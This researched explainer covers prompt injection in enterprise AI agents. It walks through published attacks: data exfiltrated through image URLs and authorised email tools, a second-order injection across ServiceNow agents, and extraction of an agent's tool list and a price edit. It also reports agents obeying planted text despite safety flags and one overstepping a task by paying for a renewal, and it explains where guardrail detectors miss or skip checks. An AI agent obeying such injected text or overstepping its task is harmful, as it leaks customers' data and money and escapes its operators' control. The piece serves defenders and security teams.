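# Prompt-injection and data-leak defences in enterprise automation, and why they are paired with human approval and deterministic robots

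## What are enterprise automation products, and how can text take control of them?

Enterprise automation products are software that companies use for routine office work, such as entering invoices, updating customer records and answering service requests. UiPath, founded in Bucharest in 2005, is one of the older vendors; Microsoft (with Copilot Studio), Salesforce (with Agentforce) and ServiceNow sell rival products. For a long time, this software followed rules that a developer had written in advance. Since about 2024, the vendors have added agents built on language models, the technology behind chatbots, which can read an unfamiliar document and choose what to do about it. An outsider who writes such a document can therefore try to control the agent by putting instructions in the text.

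### From robots to agents

Robotic process automation (RPA) is software that carries out a fixed sequence of steps in business applications. The industry calls the program that runs the sequence a robot. A robot often works through the same screens as an employee. For example, it opens the accounting system, copies the supplier's number into one field and the amount into another, and saves the entry. This suits companies with old systems that programs can't access any other way. UiPath's *How developers can harness the best of RPA and agentic AI* summarises the logic as "if X, do Y; if Y fails, escalate". Given the same input and the same state of the system, the robot does the same thing each time, which engineers call deterministic execution.

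The weakness is that somebody has to foresee every case. A redesigned screen or a document with different wording can halt a robot until a developer adjusts the robot. UiPath gives the example of a catalogue in which one supplier lists an "annual license renewal for platform access" and another a "SaaS subscription continuation fee". These may be the same item, but a program that compares the exact wording finds no match, so the case goes to a person.

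Vendors offer agents for such cases. An agent is a system in which a language model chooses the next step and carries it out by calling tools, which are functions such as reading a record, sending an email or starting a robot. Daniel Dines, UiPath's founder and chief executive, called agents the "natural evolution of RPA" in a Business Wire press release in October 2024. However, in *About agents*, a page of its user guide, UiPath describes robots as deterministic and rule-based and agents as probabilistic and adaptive. An agent may take slightly different steps to process the same invoice on different days.

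According to UiPath, an agent built with these products has four parts: a prompt, which states its role, goal and limits in ordinary language; context, the information it draws on; tools; and escalation paths for handing a case to a person. According to *Tools*, another page of UiPath's guide, tools supply business data and the power to act, and an agent without one cannot execute functions other than searching the company's documents and escalating. The list of tools therefore sets the outer limit of what the agent, or anyone who gains control of it, can do.

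The orchestration layer moves a case between agents, people and robots in a defined process. UiPath's version is called Maestro. In UiPath's description, an RPA workflow automates a task such as entering an invoice, while Maestro determines what runs next, waits for people and events, handles exceptions and keeps a record of every case. Maestro can also coordinate agents from other vendors, which UiPath stressed when it previewed the platform in early 2025.

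An agent can direct the whole job and call robots as its tools, or a fixed workflow can direct the job and call an agent only at the step that needs judgment. UiPath also describes mixtures in which each calls the other. The choice affects security because a misled agent that directs the job can change which steps happen, whereas one called by a workflow gives one wrong answer at one step.

### One invoice, handled three ways

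OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for corporate security chiefs, follows a single invoice process through three kinds of worker. In the example, a subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse, and invoice processing cannot continue without it.

| | Employee | Conventional software | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary invoice | Compares it with the purchase order and the supplier's record, then submits or queries it | Applies fixed validation and payment rules | Interprets the invoice and related correspondence, and chooses tools to process it |
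| The lapsing subscription | Recognises a new commitment and escalates | Stops, because renewal is outside its rules | May infer that renewal serves the task, and try to pay |
| What sets the limit | An approval policy tied to the employee's role | The rules themselves | Authority restricted to the task, and an approval that the agent does not control |

In the second row, the signing service may be a permitted vendor and the fee may fall under the payment limit, so every technical check can pass. But renewing the subscription commits the company to a contract, which nobody asked the agent to do. The employee knows the limits of her job and the conventional program has no step for renewals, but the agent has a goal, some tools and a plausible reason to use them.

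If an attacker adds a sentence to the invoice asking for payment into a different bank account, that sentence doesn't affect a robot that copies the figure from the "total" field, because none of the robot's steps use sentences elsewhere on the page. The robot will still copy a false account number from the account field unless a rule compares that number with the one on file. An employee will read the added sentence and may believe it, since fraudsters were sending companies false changes of bank details long before agents existed. But she reads it as a claim by whoever wrote the invoice, and she can telephone the supplier to check. An agent also reads the sentence, and what it does next depends on how a language model treats text.

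### Why a model has no firm boundary between instructions and data

A language model receives its input as one sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and predicts the next token. The sequence contains the operator's instructions, the user's request and the full text of the invoice. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) points out that these models are useful because they follow instructions found in text. However, they cannot reliably rank instructions by where they came from.

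Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, but the comparison can mislead software engineers. SQL is the language programs use to query databases. In an SQL injection, an attacker types a fragment of SQL into a field on a web page, and a carelessly written program passes it to the database, which executes it. Parameterised queries prevent this by sending the command and the user's input separately, so the database can never interpret the input as a command. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that language models offer no place to apply such a fix, because they process commands and data in the same way, by predicting the next token.

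Developers try to supply the missing boundary by wrapping each stretch of text in markers that label it as coming from the operator, the user or a tool, and by training models to give the labels priority. But *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) found that models judge who is speaking by how a text sounds rather than by its label. Even a definition of the problem is recent. *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (2024) proposed a formal definition of separating instructions from data and a way to measure it without access to a model's internal workings.

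David C accepts that marking and training make attacks harder, but objects that they impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that has no such distinction. He thinks there is a good chance that a complete fix will never arrive. His argument is based on how current models work and is not offered as proof about all future ones, but it is still the safer assumption for a company buying an agent today. He suggests treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that an outsider can induce to use privileges the outsider lacks. Engineers can usually fix an ordinary confused deputy. Because a language model may never be completely fixed, he advises them to limit what it can do. If the remaining risk is unacceptable for a system, he says, a language model may be the wrong technology for it.

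### Injection, direct and indirect, and plain error

Prompt injection is text that makes a language model follow an attacker's instructions instead of its operator's. Willison coined the term in 2022, by analogy with SQL injection. In the direct form, the attacker types the text into the system as its user. In the indirect form, he places it in content that the system will read later, such as a web page, a form or an email, and may never use the system himself. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, 2023) described the indirect form when most people assumed that only the user prompted a model, and demonstrated it against Microsoft's Bing chat among other systems. In David C's example from recruitment, a candidate hides a line in a CV telling the model to approve it for interview, and the screening software treats the line as one of its instructions.

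Both forms reach enterprise products. A customer-service agent takes typed messages from strangers, so it is constantly exposed to direct injection. For an agent that works behind the scenes on documents, indirect injection is the greater worry, because the attacker needs no account or password, only the address where suppliers send their invoices.

Willison also distinguishes prompt injection from jailbreaking, in which a user persuades a chatbot to say something its maker has forbidden. He insists on the distinction because developers who confuse the two tend to conclude that injection is only an embarrassment for the model's maker, and so they ignore it.

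Unlike either of these, the subscription renewal was an ordinary model error, in which an agent pursues a legitimate request in a way nobody intended. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, an issue brief from an industry body, also treats accidents separately from attacks, but notes that many of the same controls apply to both. For example, a limit on what an agent may pay works whether the agent is mistaken or manipulated. But error rates are a poor guide to attacks. If an agent mishandles one ordinary invoice in a thousand, its mistakes will be scattered and most may cost little, whereas an attacker chooses the most valuable mistake available and can keep rewording the text until it works.

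### Three conditions for a data leak

Injected text can do harm only through what the agent can reach. In June 2025, Willison used the name "lethal trifecta" for three conditions that together expose an agent to data theft: it has access to private data, it is exposed to untrusted content (any text or image an attacker could have influenced), and it can communicate with the outside in a way that could carry the data off (exfiltration). An agent that meets all three is vulnerable to an attacker who asks it to fetch private data and send it out. Each of these dangers was already known, and Greshake had listed data theft among the effects of indirect injection. Willison added a test that non-specialists can apply to a list of tools, and the Frontier Model Forum now recommends it as a framework.

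The third condition, a way to send data out, is easy to overlook because it covers more than email. Willison counts any tool that can make a web request, including by loading an image from an address that contains the stolen data or showing a link for the user to click. OpenAI makes the related point that two tools may each pass a security review, one because it only reads customer records and the other because it only sends messages, yet together make it possible to leak data. Requiring approval for the outgoing message does not fully solve the problem, since the agent has already read the sensitive records by then and may have another permitted way to send them out.

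In principle, a company can remove any one of the three conditions. For an email agent, the Frontier Model Forum suggests letting it process only messages from trusted senders, narrowing the part of the inbox it can see, or letting it write only to approved recipients, but concedes that each restriction makes the agent less useful. An agent that processes invoices has to read what suppliers send and look up company records, so its ability to send data out is the easiest condition to restrict. When researchers have reported leaks, vendors have mostly fixed them by blocking the route the data took out.

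### The $18,400 invoice

An invented case combines these dangers in one document. A company receives a PDF invoice for $18,400 from a supplier it has dealt with for years, and the amount matches the purchase order. The PDF also contains instructions for whatever agent processes it to pay into a new bank account and email the company's supplier list to an outside address. Like the line in the CV, this text may be hidden, so that a person glancing at the page sees a normal invoice. Someone who has broken into the supplier's mailbox could have added it. The agent has ordinary tools for its job, which let it read purchase orders and supplier records, propose a payment, and send email.

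If the agent follows both instructions, the company suffers two harms. The first is that $18,400 goes to a stranger while the real supplier still expects its money. This takes only untrusted text and a tool that can start a payment. It doesn't require all three of Willison's conditions, because no private data has to leave the company. The second harm is a data leak, which meets all three conditions because the supplier list is private data, the PDF is untrusted content and email provides a way to send the list out.

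The payment and the email need different defences. Checking the new account number against the one on file would catch the payment, and so might an attentive person who has to approve it. Neither would stop the email, which the agent could send while it is still preparing the payment for review. A rule that the agent may write only to approved addresses would keep the supplier list inside the company but would not stop the $18,400 payment. Checking the supplier's name and the payment amount would not stop the payment or the email, since the name and amount are correct.

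In VentureBeat's *UiPath's new orchestrator guides AI agents to follow your enterprise's rules*, an interview from the platform's launch in 2025, Dines described an arrangement in which an agent recommends, a person approves and a robot executes. The robot handles execution because, in his view, transactions have to be completely reliable and agents are not.

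## How have researchers made these products leak data?

Between September 2025 and April 2026, four security firms published five attacks like the one in the invented invoice example, on real products from Salesforce, Microsoft and ServiceNow. The researchers typed instructions into a web form, a support ticket or a chat window, and an agent with access to company records followed them, so none of the researchers had to steal a password.

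Such disclosures often include a CVE number and a CVSS score. The CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number identifies a flaw in a public catalogue, which security departments use to track what needs fixing. The CVSS score rates the flaw's severity from 0 to 10, where 7.0 and above counts as high and 9.0 and above as critical. It doesn't measure how many companies have been attacked through the flaw.

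All four firms sell security products, so they gain when their findings sound alarming. *Copilot Studio Agent Vulnerability to Prompt Injection* (Office 365 for IT Pros, 2025) expresses an instinctive suspicion of researchers' reports for this reason, but calls an earlier one, by Zenity Labs, "sobering". Zenity built a replica of an agent that the consultancy McKinsey had made with Copilot Studio. It sent the replica an email containing an injection, and the replica replied with customer data. Microsoft fixed that flaw in April 2025. Two of the five later attacks, including one on Copilot Studio, also sent data out by email.

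### Two leaks through a sales form

Salesforce's main product is a customer relationship management (CRM) system, a database in which a company records its customers, prospects and dealings with them. Agentforce agents work on that database. Many companies also switch on Web-to-Lead, a feature that puts an enquiry form on their public website and stores each submission as a "lead", the record of a possible customer. Anyone can fill in the form, which usually has a free-text field for a description.

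Sasi Levi of Noma Security put instructions in that field. Noma reported the attack to Salesforce on 28 July 2025 and named it ForcedLeak, according to The Hacker News' *Salesforce Patches Critical ForcedLeak* (2025). The instructions took effect only when an employee later asked the agent about that lead, because the agent then read the description along with the rest of the record. The agent looked up the email addresses of the company's leads and ended its answer with an image whose web address contained them. A browser has to request an image from the server named in its web address, so displaying the answer sent the email addresses to the attacker's server without the employee clicking on anything.

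Salesforce's defence against this was a content security policy, a rule that tells the browser which sites it may load things from. As Willison explains in *ForcedLeak*, the policy was supposed to block images from unknown addresses, but its list of permitted sites was out of date and still included a domain connected with Salesforce whose registration had expired. Noma's researchers registered the domain for about $5, according to Particle.news' *Salesforce Patches 'ForcedLeak' in Agentforce After Researchers Expose AI-Driven Data Leak Risk*, and the browser then treated their server as trusted.

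Noma, which discovered ForcedLeak, gave it a CVSS score of 9.4, in the critical range, according to Dataconomy's *Salesforce Agentforce hit by Noma ForcedLeak exploit* (2025). Hackread's *ForcedLeak Flaw in Salesforce Agentforce AI Agent Exposed CRM Data* reports that the score was initially 9.1. The rating is therefore not independent, but the facts that support a high score aren't in doubt, since an outsider could plant the text and the agent had access to the CRM.

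By 8 September 2025 Salesforce was enforcing a list of trusted addresses for Agentforce and for Einstein, its other line of AI features. Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed* reports that the company also recovered the expired domain. Noma published its findings on 25 September. The fix addressed how data left the system, but an agent that read a malicious lead could still treat the description as instructions, and the damage then depended on what other tools the agent had.

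The start-up Capsule Security demonstrated this in April 2026 with an attack it called PipeLeak. The attacker's text again entered through a public lead form that required no login, and took effect when an employee asked the agent to review the lead. The agent then fetched lead records with a function named GetLeadsInformation and emailed them out, as CSO Online's *Copilot and Agentforce fall to form-based prompt injection tricks* (2026) describes. The list of trusted addresses did not stop the attack, because the agent sent the data with an email tool its owner had given it instead of loading an image from the attacker's site.

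Capsule's researchers also used PipeLeak to make the agent retrieve records in bulk, so one form submission could expose much of the database, not just the lead the employee had asked about. Naor Paz, Capsule's chief executive, told VentureBeat that the tests never reached a limit on how much data the agent would send (*Microsoft patched a Copilot Studio prompt injection. The data exfiltrated anyway*, 2026). The employee saw no sign that any data had left the company.

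Salesforce accepted that the injection worked but called the email route "configuration-specific". It pointed out that customers can require a person to approve the agent's actions, which would have let someone review the outgoing email. Paz objected that an agent is hardly an agent if a person must approve its every operation. But a company could require approval only for messages to outside addresses, which would have interrupted this attack and left the agent free to do its other work. Capsule's complaint about defaults is harder to answer, because customers have to know about the danger before they can decide to switch on an optional safeguard.

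It is less clear what Salesforce has changed. When Capsule published, Salesforce had issued neither a CVE number nor a public advisory for PipeLeak, according to VentureBeat. But CISO Whisperer's *Microsoft and Salesforce Patch AI Agent Flaws That Could Leak Sensitive Data* reports that Salesforce has addressed the flaw, and Claw Times, a small news site, quotes Salesforce as saying so. Both accounts can be true if Salesforce changed its service without announcing it. In that case, customers have no official description of the change to check their agents against.

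### ShareLeak, and whether Microsoft's patch held

Capsule published a second attack on the same day, against agents built with Copilot Studio. Many companies keep shared documents and lists in Microsoft's SharePoint, and some also use it for public forms. Submitting a form can start a Copilot Studio agent automatically, so an attacker doesn't have to wait for an employee to ask the agent about the form.

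The researchers entered text in the form's comment field that looked like a message from the system. In Capsule's tests, Copilot Studio joined the comment directly to the agent's instructions without cleaning or separating it. Ye and colleagues found that models treat such imitations as genuine. The agent dropped its original task, searched its connected SharePoint lists for customers' names, addresses and phone numbers, and sent them through Outlook to an email address the researchers controlled.

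Two protections were running, and neither stopped the email. Microsoft's safety mechanisms flagged the request as suspicious, but the agent carried it out anyway. VentureBeat and CSO Online both report this without explaining it. The mechanisms may have been able to flag the request but not block it. The other protection was data loss prevention (DLP), software that watches for sensitive information leaving a company. It didn't react because the message went out through an Outlook action that the system treated as authorised. As with PipeLeak, the agent used only tools it was allowed to use.

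Microsoft gave the flaw a CVE number, CVE-2026-21520, and a score of 7.5, which is high but not critical. The score reflects an attack that is simple to carry out and needs no account. Capsule Security (2026) calls the flaw "critical" in a press release announcing the company's launch and a $7 million investment. Microsoft's score is the better guide, although a company with sensitive lists connected to a public form would have had reason to treat the flaw as urgent. Capsule thought it "highly unusual" for Microsoft to assign a CVE number to an injection in a platform for building agents. Many security departments organise their work around the CVE catalogue and can easily miss a flaw that has no entry.

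Accounts differ on whether the leak survived Microsoft's patch. Claw Times reported that the patch did not hold. According to VentureBeat, Capsule found the flaw on 24 November 2025, and Microsoft confirmed it on 5 December and patched it on 15 January 2026. VentureBeat reports no leak after that date, although its headline, with the words "exfiltrated anyway", seems to suggest one. The article's sentence about data leaving "anyway" refers to Capsule's original tests, in which the safety mechanism raised a flag but the email was still sent.

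Both companies treat the flaw as fixed. Capsule Security describes ShareLeak as patched, though it would have had a strong commercial reason to announce that Microsoft's patch had failed. The CVE record that Microsoft supplied, MITRE's *Copilot Studio Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), labels its link to Microsoft's advisory as a patch, and a copy of the advisory's details at STAR Labs (2026) lists an "official fix". The most likely explanation for the disagreement is that some readers took the headline to mean that the patch had failed, when in fact the earlier safety flag had.

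That leaves it unclear how much the patch covers. Microsoft patched Copilot Studio on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install or inspect. In its advisory for another Copilot flaw, CVE-2026-24301, Microsoft explains that it publishes such entries for transparency after it has dealt with the problem. In its announcement, Capsule doesn't mention retrying the attack with different wording. Customers can reasonably believe that the published attack no longer works, but they have no evidence about variations of it.

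VentureBeat advises companies with agents of this type to search their records from 24 November to 15 January for signs of theft. That period starts too late, because 24 November is when Capsule discovered the flaw. The flaw must have existed before then, so an agent connected to a public form in October may also have been exposed.

### One ServiceNow ticket copied into another

Companies use ServiceNow's software to handle internal requests, such as a ticket an employee opens with the IT department when a laptop fails. ServiceNow's AI features, called Now Assist, include agents that read and sort these tickets. In November 2025, the security firm AppOmni published an attack in which an employee with very few rights used these agents to read a ticket she was not allowed to open. Aaron Costello, who then led the firm's security research, called the method second-order prompt injection. The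 attacker's text misleads a fairly harmless agent, which then passes the attacker's task to more capable agents.

The attack relied on a feature called agent discovery. If a Now Assist agent can't finish a job alone, one software component searches the team for an agent that can, and another manages the flow of work between agents. Costello used two agents that ServiceNow supplies ready-made. One reads an incident ticket and categorises it. The other can read, create and update records in a large group of tables, including the one that holds the tickets.

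He then created a user who could file tickets but not read other people's, and as that user he filed a ticket with instructions in its description. Later an administrator asked the categorising agent to deal with the ticket. The instructions were to fetch the description of a different, confidential ticket and paste it into the first one. The categorising agent couldn't do this, so the software found the record-management agent, which could. The low-privileged user owned the first ticket and only had to open it to read the confidential text.

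ServiceNow's access rules had correctly kept that user out of the confidential ticket, but the agents could still open it. Now Assist agents normally act with the rights of whoever starts the conversation, in this case an administrator, rather than those of whoever wrote the text they read. This made them confused deputies in David C's sense. ServiceNow's own protection against prompt injection was on throughout the test.

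The data leaked through an ordinary ticket field, not by email or web request, so restrictions on outside addresses would not have helped. In other tests, Costello got agents to email records out on a system set up to allow it. With more elaborate text, he also got them to give a user the administrator's role. This is arguably worse than a leak, since an attacker with that role no longer needs the agent.

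Costello's account gives no severity score or CVE number. When he contacted ServiceNow, its security staff confirmed that the behaviour was intended and updated the documentation to make it clearer. He agrees with them that the cause is configuration, not a bug. The agents found one another, acted with the rights of the person who started them, and updated records, all as designed. The attack required a combination of settings that customers control. The language model had to support agent discovery, the two agents had to be in the same team and marked as discoverable, and their tools had to run without a person's supervision.

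This reasoning is sound, but it overstates the customer's responsibility. Both available language models supported discovery. By default, ServiceNow also grouped agents deployed to the same channel into one team and marked them as discoverable when they were published. Costello says that administrators often don't realise this has happened, so a company could have met the first three conditions without making a decision about any of them. The fourth is different, because the attack fails if the tools that change records or send email must wait for someone to review each action. A separate setting that forces all of an agent's tools to run unsupervised is off by default, which is the safer choice.

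If a vendor accepts that a flaw is a bug, it can fix its service for every customer at once, as Microsoft did with ShareLeak, but if it calls the flaw a configuration issue, each customer has to find and change the settings. Costello recommends putting agents in small teams that each do one task, so that an agent reading text from ordinary users can't reach one that edits records. He concedes that this limits the damage but doesn't prevent the injection. He also recommends monitoring, which AppOmni sells.

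### Free travel by chat

Tenable's *Microsoft Copilot Studio Security Risk* (December 2025) describes a direct attack. Tenable, another security firm, built a travel agent in Copilot Studio to serve customers by chat. It could make and change bookings, send a summary, and answer questions about extras such as a spa day. The bookings were in a SharePoint file that Tenable had filled with invented names and credit card details.

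The agent's main protection was a set of restrictive instructions in its prompt. It refused when the researchers simply asked which tools it had. When they rephrased the request to resemble instructions to the agent, the agent listed all of its actions with a description of each. The list contained no customer data, but the researchers learned from it what to try next.

Tenable had also tried to limit the agent to one booking at a time by giving it the SharePoint action that fetches a single item, not the one that fetches many. When the researchers asked for bookings 23 to 25 in one message, the agent used the single-item action three times and returned three customers' card details. Tenable stresses that this took no trick. The agent could not check whether the person in the chat had made the bookings, so anyone who guessed a booking number could read the record. This mistake is familiar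 to developers of ordinary websites, and resistance to prompt injection would not have fixed it.

The price change did involve an injection, which the researchers used to make the agent change a booking's price from $1,000 to $0. The agent had an action for updating bookings so that customers could change their dates and number of guests, but that action could edit every field in the record, including the price. As with the invoice payment, the harm would be lost money, not leaked data.

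Tenable reports no severity score and no response from Microsoft. Because Tenable designed the agent itself, its test doesn't show how many companies have built agents with such loose restrictions, but it does show how easily a well-meaning designer could. Copilot Studio lets employees build agents without programming, and both of the limits Tenable tried look sensible to someone who doesn't know how the agent will use its tools. Tenable advises splitting up data stores and restricting write access to the fields a task needs. Either measure is more dependable than an instruction in the prompt because it still applies after an attacker has misled the agent.

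### Demonstrations, crimes and untested products

All five attacks are researchers' demonstrations, so they prove that a path for leaking data existed but not that a criminal used it. The ShareLeak advisory details on the STAR Labs site describe exploit code as "unproven", and the site links to no public example. It also gives a statistical forecast, dated 14 August 2026, of about a 1.4 per cent chance of exploitation over the following 30 days.

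These figures are only mildly reassuring, because a company might not notice such a theft and so might not report it. The employee in the PipeLeak test saw nothing unusual, and in the ShareLeak test the data left in a permitted email that the DLP software did not flag. Either method could leave behind a form submission and a sent message, which would look like normal business unless someone read them.

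Researchers have found similar leaks in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Microsoft's office programs, which is separate from Copilot Studio. In June 2025, Microsoft patched one called EchoLeak, which had a severity score of 9.3. A later one, SearchLeak, combined several weaknesses so that one click on an innocent-looking link could expose a victim's emails, security codes, calendar and files. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, Microsoft rated SearchLeak (CVE-2026-42824) critical and has fixed it. Such an assistant usually has access to one employee's mailbox and documents, whereas the agents in the PipeLeak and ShareLeak tests had access to a company's customer records.

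None of the five disclosures concerns UiPath or its long-standing RPA competitors, Automation Anywhere and SS&C Blue Prism, but this does not show that their agents are safer. A flaw is published only if a researcher chose that product, had access to it and was free to describe the result, so the list partly reflects where researchers have looked. A UiPath agent that reads suppliers' emails, looks up company records and can write to any address would still meet all three of Willison's conditions for a leak.

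The table's last column lists a control that would have blocked the path the researchers used. Other paths might have remained open, as they did in Agentforce after Salesforce fixed ForcedLeak.

| Attack | Entry point | Data reached | Exit route | Missing control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ForcedLeak (Agentforce) | Description field of a public sales form | Leads' email addresses in the CRM | Image request to an expired domain that was still on the permitted list | An up-to-date list of permitted addresses |
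| PipeLeak (Agentforce) | Public sales form | Lead records, in bulk | Email sent with the agent's own tool | A limit on recipients, or approval of outside messages |
| ShareLeak (Copilot Studio) | Comment field of a SharePoint form | Customers' names, addresses and phone numbers | Email through an authorised Outlook action | A limit on recipients, or a safety flag that blocks the action |
| Second-order injection (Now Assist) | Description of a support ticket | A confidential ticket | Text copied into the attacker's own ticket | Supervision of tools that change records, or separate teams of agents |
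| Travel agent (Copilot Studio) | Chat with the agent | Other customers' bookings and card details (invented) | The chat itself; the agent also changed a price | A check on who owns the booking, and no write access to the price |

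## How do the products detect injected instructions, and how often do they miss them?

UiPath, Microsoft and ServiceNow each offer a detector that searches text for injected instructions before it reaches a model. These detectors are guardrails, which are checks on an agent's inputs, outputs or tool calls that can log, block or escalate what they find. The companies' documentation explains where the detectors look and what happens when they find something, but gives no figure for how many attacks they miss. They do miss some, since AppOmni's attack on Now Assist succeeded while ServiceNow's protection was running.

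### One invoice on its way through UiPath's checks

UiPath guardrails can work at three levels, which the company calls scopes. According to the *Guardrails* page of UiPath's user guide, an agent-level guardrail evaluates the agent's own prompts, a model-level one monitors what passes between the agent and the model, and a tool-level one validates a tool's inputs and outputs. A guardrail also has a stage, which determines whether it runs before or after the step.

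Both settings matter for the $18,400 invoice with hidden instructions. Suppose a workflow starts the agent with a short request to process a new invoice, and the agent has a tool for opening the PDF. The run goes like this:

1. The request enters the agent. It contains nothing harmful.
2. The agent sends the model its instructions and the request. The model chooses the tool that opens the PDF.
3. The tool returns the invoice's text, including the hidden instructions.
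4. The agent sends the model everything it has gathered so far, which now includes those instructions.
5. If the model obeys them, it calls the email tool and passes it the supplier list.

A detector has to find injected instructions at step 3 or step 4, because by step 5 they have already worked. UiPath's detectors can run only at step 4. According to UiPath's developer documentation, also titled *Guardrails*, the check for "user prompt attacks" runs only before model calls. The older "prompt injection" check has the same limit, according to *fix(uipath-agents): update guardrails guide with new validators and corrections*, an unofficial copy of a change to a UiPath guide. UiPath's checks for personal data and harmful content can also run on a tool's output.

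The older check scores how much a text resembles an attack, and the guardrail triggers if the score reaches a threshold the administrator has chosen. UiPath's *Out-of-the-box guardrails*, in its December 2025 version, gives 0.8 as an example and says that higher values make detection "stricter" and reduce false positives. A higher threshold can also miss more attacks, so an administrator could easily be misled by taking "stricter" to mean safer. If the invoice scores 0.85, a threshold of 0.8 catches it but a threshold of 0.9 lets it through.

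The administrator then chooses an action. "Log" records the event and lets the agent continue, so the supplier list would still leave the company, even if the log entry had the highest severity, "error". "Block" stops the run, and "escalate" hands the case to a person. UiPath recommends blocking for production agents that handle sensitive or business-critical data. It also recommends testing thresholds in evaluation sessions first, which only works if the administrator has left the guardrail's separate setting for evaluations switched on.

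A developer can also write a fixed rule for a tool, for example that the email tool may run only if the recipient's address ends with the company's own domain. At step 5, this rule checks the address instead of looking for injection, so it gives the same result however cleverly the attacker has worded the invoice.

### One agent at a time, or the whole organisation

UiPath's first guardrails applied to individual agents. *Agents Release Notes* (Eslami, 2025) announced the first two, for personal data and prompt injection, as a preview in November 2025. Each agent's builder had to add them, which leaves a company dependent on what each builder knows. Tenable's travel agent showed that a design can look sensible and still be unsafe.

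In May 2026 UiPath added central guardrails. An administrator enables them once, in the policy that governs the organisation's use of outside AI models, and nobody has to reconfigure the agents. According to the *May 2026* release notes for UiPath's governance product, each guardrail then applies to every model call by the selected products in a tenant, which is one of a customer's separate environments on UiPath's cloud.

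The central version offers less control over the detector. UiPath's *Settings for AI Trust Layer Policies* lists no threshold for prompt injection and no choice of action, so the administrator can only turn the check on. It also does not explain what happens to a request that the detector flags. A company that relies on the check should find this out, because a flag alone did not stop the email in the ShareLeak test.

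UiPath's central injection check supports autonomous agents, conversational agents, the workflow activities that call a language model, and the calls made by another guardrail, LLM as Judge. The list does not include Document Understanding, UiPath's product for extracting data from documents, although some of that product's features also call outside models. A customer with its own subscription to a supported safety vendor can apply that vendor's check to all model calls, including those from unlisted products.

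UiPath's Automation Suite, the edition that customers run on their own servers, offers fewer options. As of April 2026, the *Guardrails* page in its version 2.2510 user guide describes guardrails only at the tool level and directs readers to custom rules rather than a ready-made injection detector.

The per-agent guardrails had another weakness as of December 2025. They required particular licensing plans, and if a company lost the entitlement after setting them up, its agents would "simply skip those guardrails during execution" without failing. UiPath's release notes for May and September 2026 list no change to this, so it is unclear whether agents still skip the checks, but it is prudent to assume they do.

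A skipped check is hard to notice. UiPath's *Monitoring guardrails* describes a trace view that records the guardrails an agent has triggered. If no agent has triggered the injection detector for a month, the company may have received no attacks, the detector may have missed them, or it may not have run. Occasionally sending a harmless test attack through each agent would reveal a detector that has stopped running.

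### From Noma to Microsoft, mostly

In December 2025, UiPath's prompt-injection guardrail used a detector from Noma Security, the firm that discovered ForcedLeak. Noma hosted its service in the United States, so UiPath warned that text sent for checking might leave the customer's region. A European company whose invoices contain personal details therefore had a reason to hesitate before enabling the guardrail.

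On 21 May 2026 UiPath introduced two checks that use Microsoft's technology. One was a central prompt-injection guardrail that runs on the Azure AI Content Safety cloud service. The other was a per-agent guardrail for user prompt attacks, which customers could enable "alongside" the existing prompt-injection guardrail, according to UiPath's *May 2026* release notes for agents. UiPath did not announce that it was replacing Noma.

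Noma was still an option in early October, when UiPath (2026) announced a preview that let customers use their own guardrail subscriptions from Azure or Noma. The guardrail vendor would then evaluate the text under the customer's contract and in the customer's region.

The central check has changed supplier, while the suppliers of the per-agent checks are more mixed. The Noma-based check in the December guide had an adjustable threshold, whereas the Microsoft-based check for user prompt attacks has no parameters and returns a yes or a no. UiPath has used the name "prompt injection" for checks from both suppliers, but a company that has tested one detector can't use a good result to judge the other.

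### Does the central check read the invoice?

UiPath's October 2026 documentation does not specify whether the central guardrail for prompt injection checks documents or tool results. UiPath says the guardrail runs before the model call, "analyzing user prompts for malicious or manipulative instructions", but an invoice is not ordinarily a user prompt. The central check for personal data, by contrast, has a setting for text, files or both.

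UiPath's description of its central check gives another reason to doubt that it detects instructions hidden by a third party. UiPath says the check detects "user prompt attacks", which is Microsoft's term for a user trying to get round the system's rules. Microsoft uses a different term, "document attacks", for instructions that a third party hides in an email, a web page or a file. Developers using Microsoft's detector, Prompt Shields, select protection against each risk separately.

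However, some evidence suggests that the detector does check the PDF's text. By step 4 of the invoice's journey, that text is in the request to the model, so the check would include it if the detector examines the entire request. UiPath's December 2025 guide said that its guardrail monitored "all LLM requests and responses". The unofficial copy of the developer guide goes further and describes the Microsoft-based check as detecting "indirect prompt injection", but that phrase comes from the description line of a sample configuration, and UiPath's product documentation doesn't repeat it.

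The answer depends on what UiPath sends to Microsoft's service and how it labels the text. If UiPath sends only the user's message, the service never receives the invoice. If it sends the whole conversation as a user prompt, the service checks the invoice for the wrong kinds of attack. Microsoft's categories of user prompt attack include demands to ignore the rules, invented conversations, role-play and encoded text. Its categories of document attack include all of those and others, such as fraud and data theft. The text in the $18,400 invoice is an attempt at both fraud and data theft, and it can be worded politely, without telling the model to ignore anything.

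A customer can test this by planting a harmless instruction in a sample document and checking whether the guardrail triggers. Whatever the result, developers who write agents in code could have their program submit the invoice for checking before the agent reads it. UiPath's Python documentation, on a page also called *Guardrails*, describes a service that checks any text the developer passes to it.

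### Microsoft's two shields

Prompt Shields is part of Microsoft Foundry, the company's platform for building AI applications, and developers choose where it scans. It checks for user prompt attacks in the user's input, and can check for document attacks in both the user's input and a tool's response. It can therefore inspect the invoice at step 3, as soon as the tool returns it. If the developer enables only the scan of user input, Prompt Shields misses attacks that arrive through a tool. In its troubleshooting advice, Microsoft tells developers to check that the scan points match where attacks occur.

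The developer also chooses whether Prompt Shields annotates attacks or blocks them. With each request, it returns two values, "detected" (whether it found an attack) and "filtered" (whether it stopped one). In annotate mode, it can detect an attack without filtering it. This would look just like what happened in the ShareLeak test, although neither Capsule nor Microsoft has said that this setting was the cause.

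Microsoft suggests that developers troubled by false alarms switch from block to annotate, or exempt trusted sources from document scanning. Both changes reduce disruption but also weaken the defence. The long-standing supplier in the invoice example is the kind of source an administrator would exempt, but an attacker may have broken into its mailbox.

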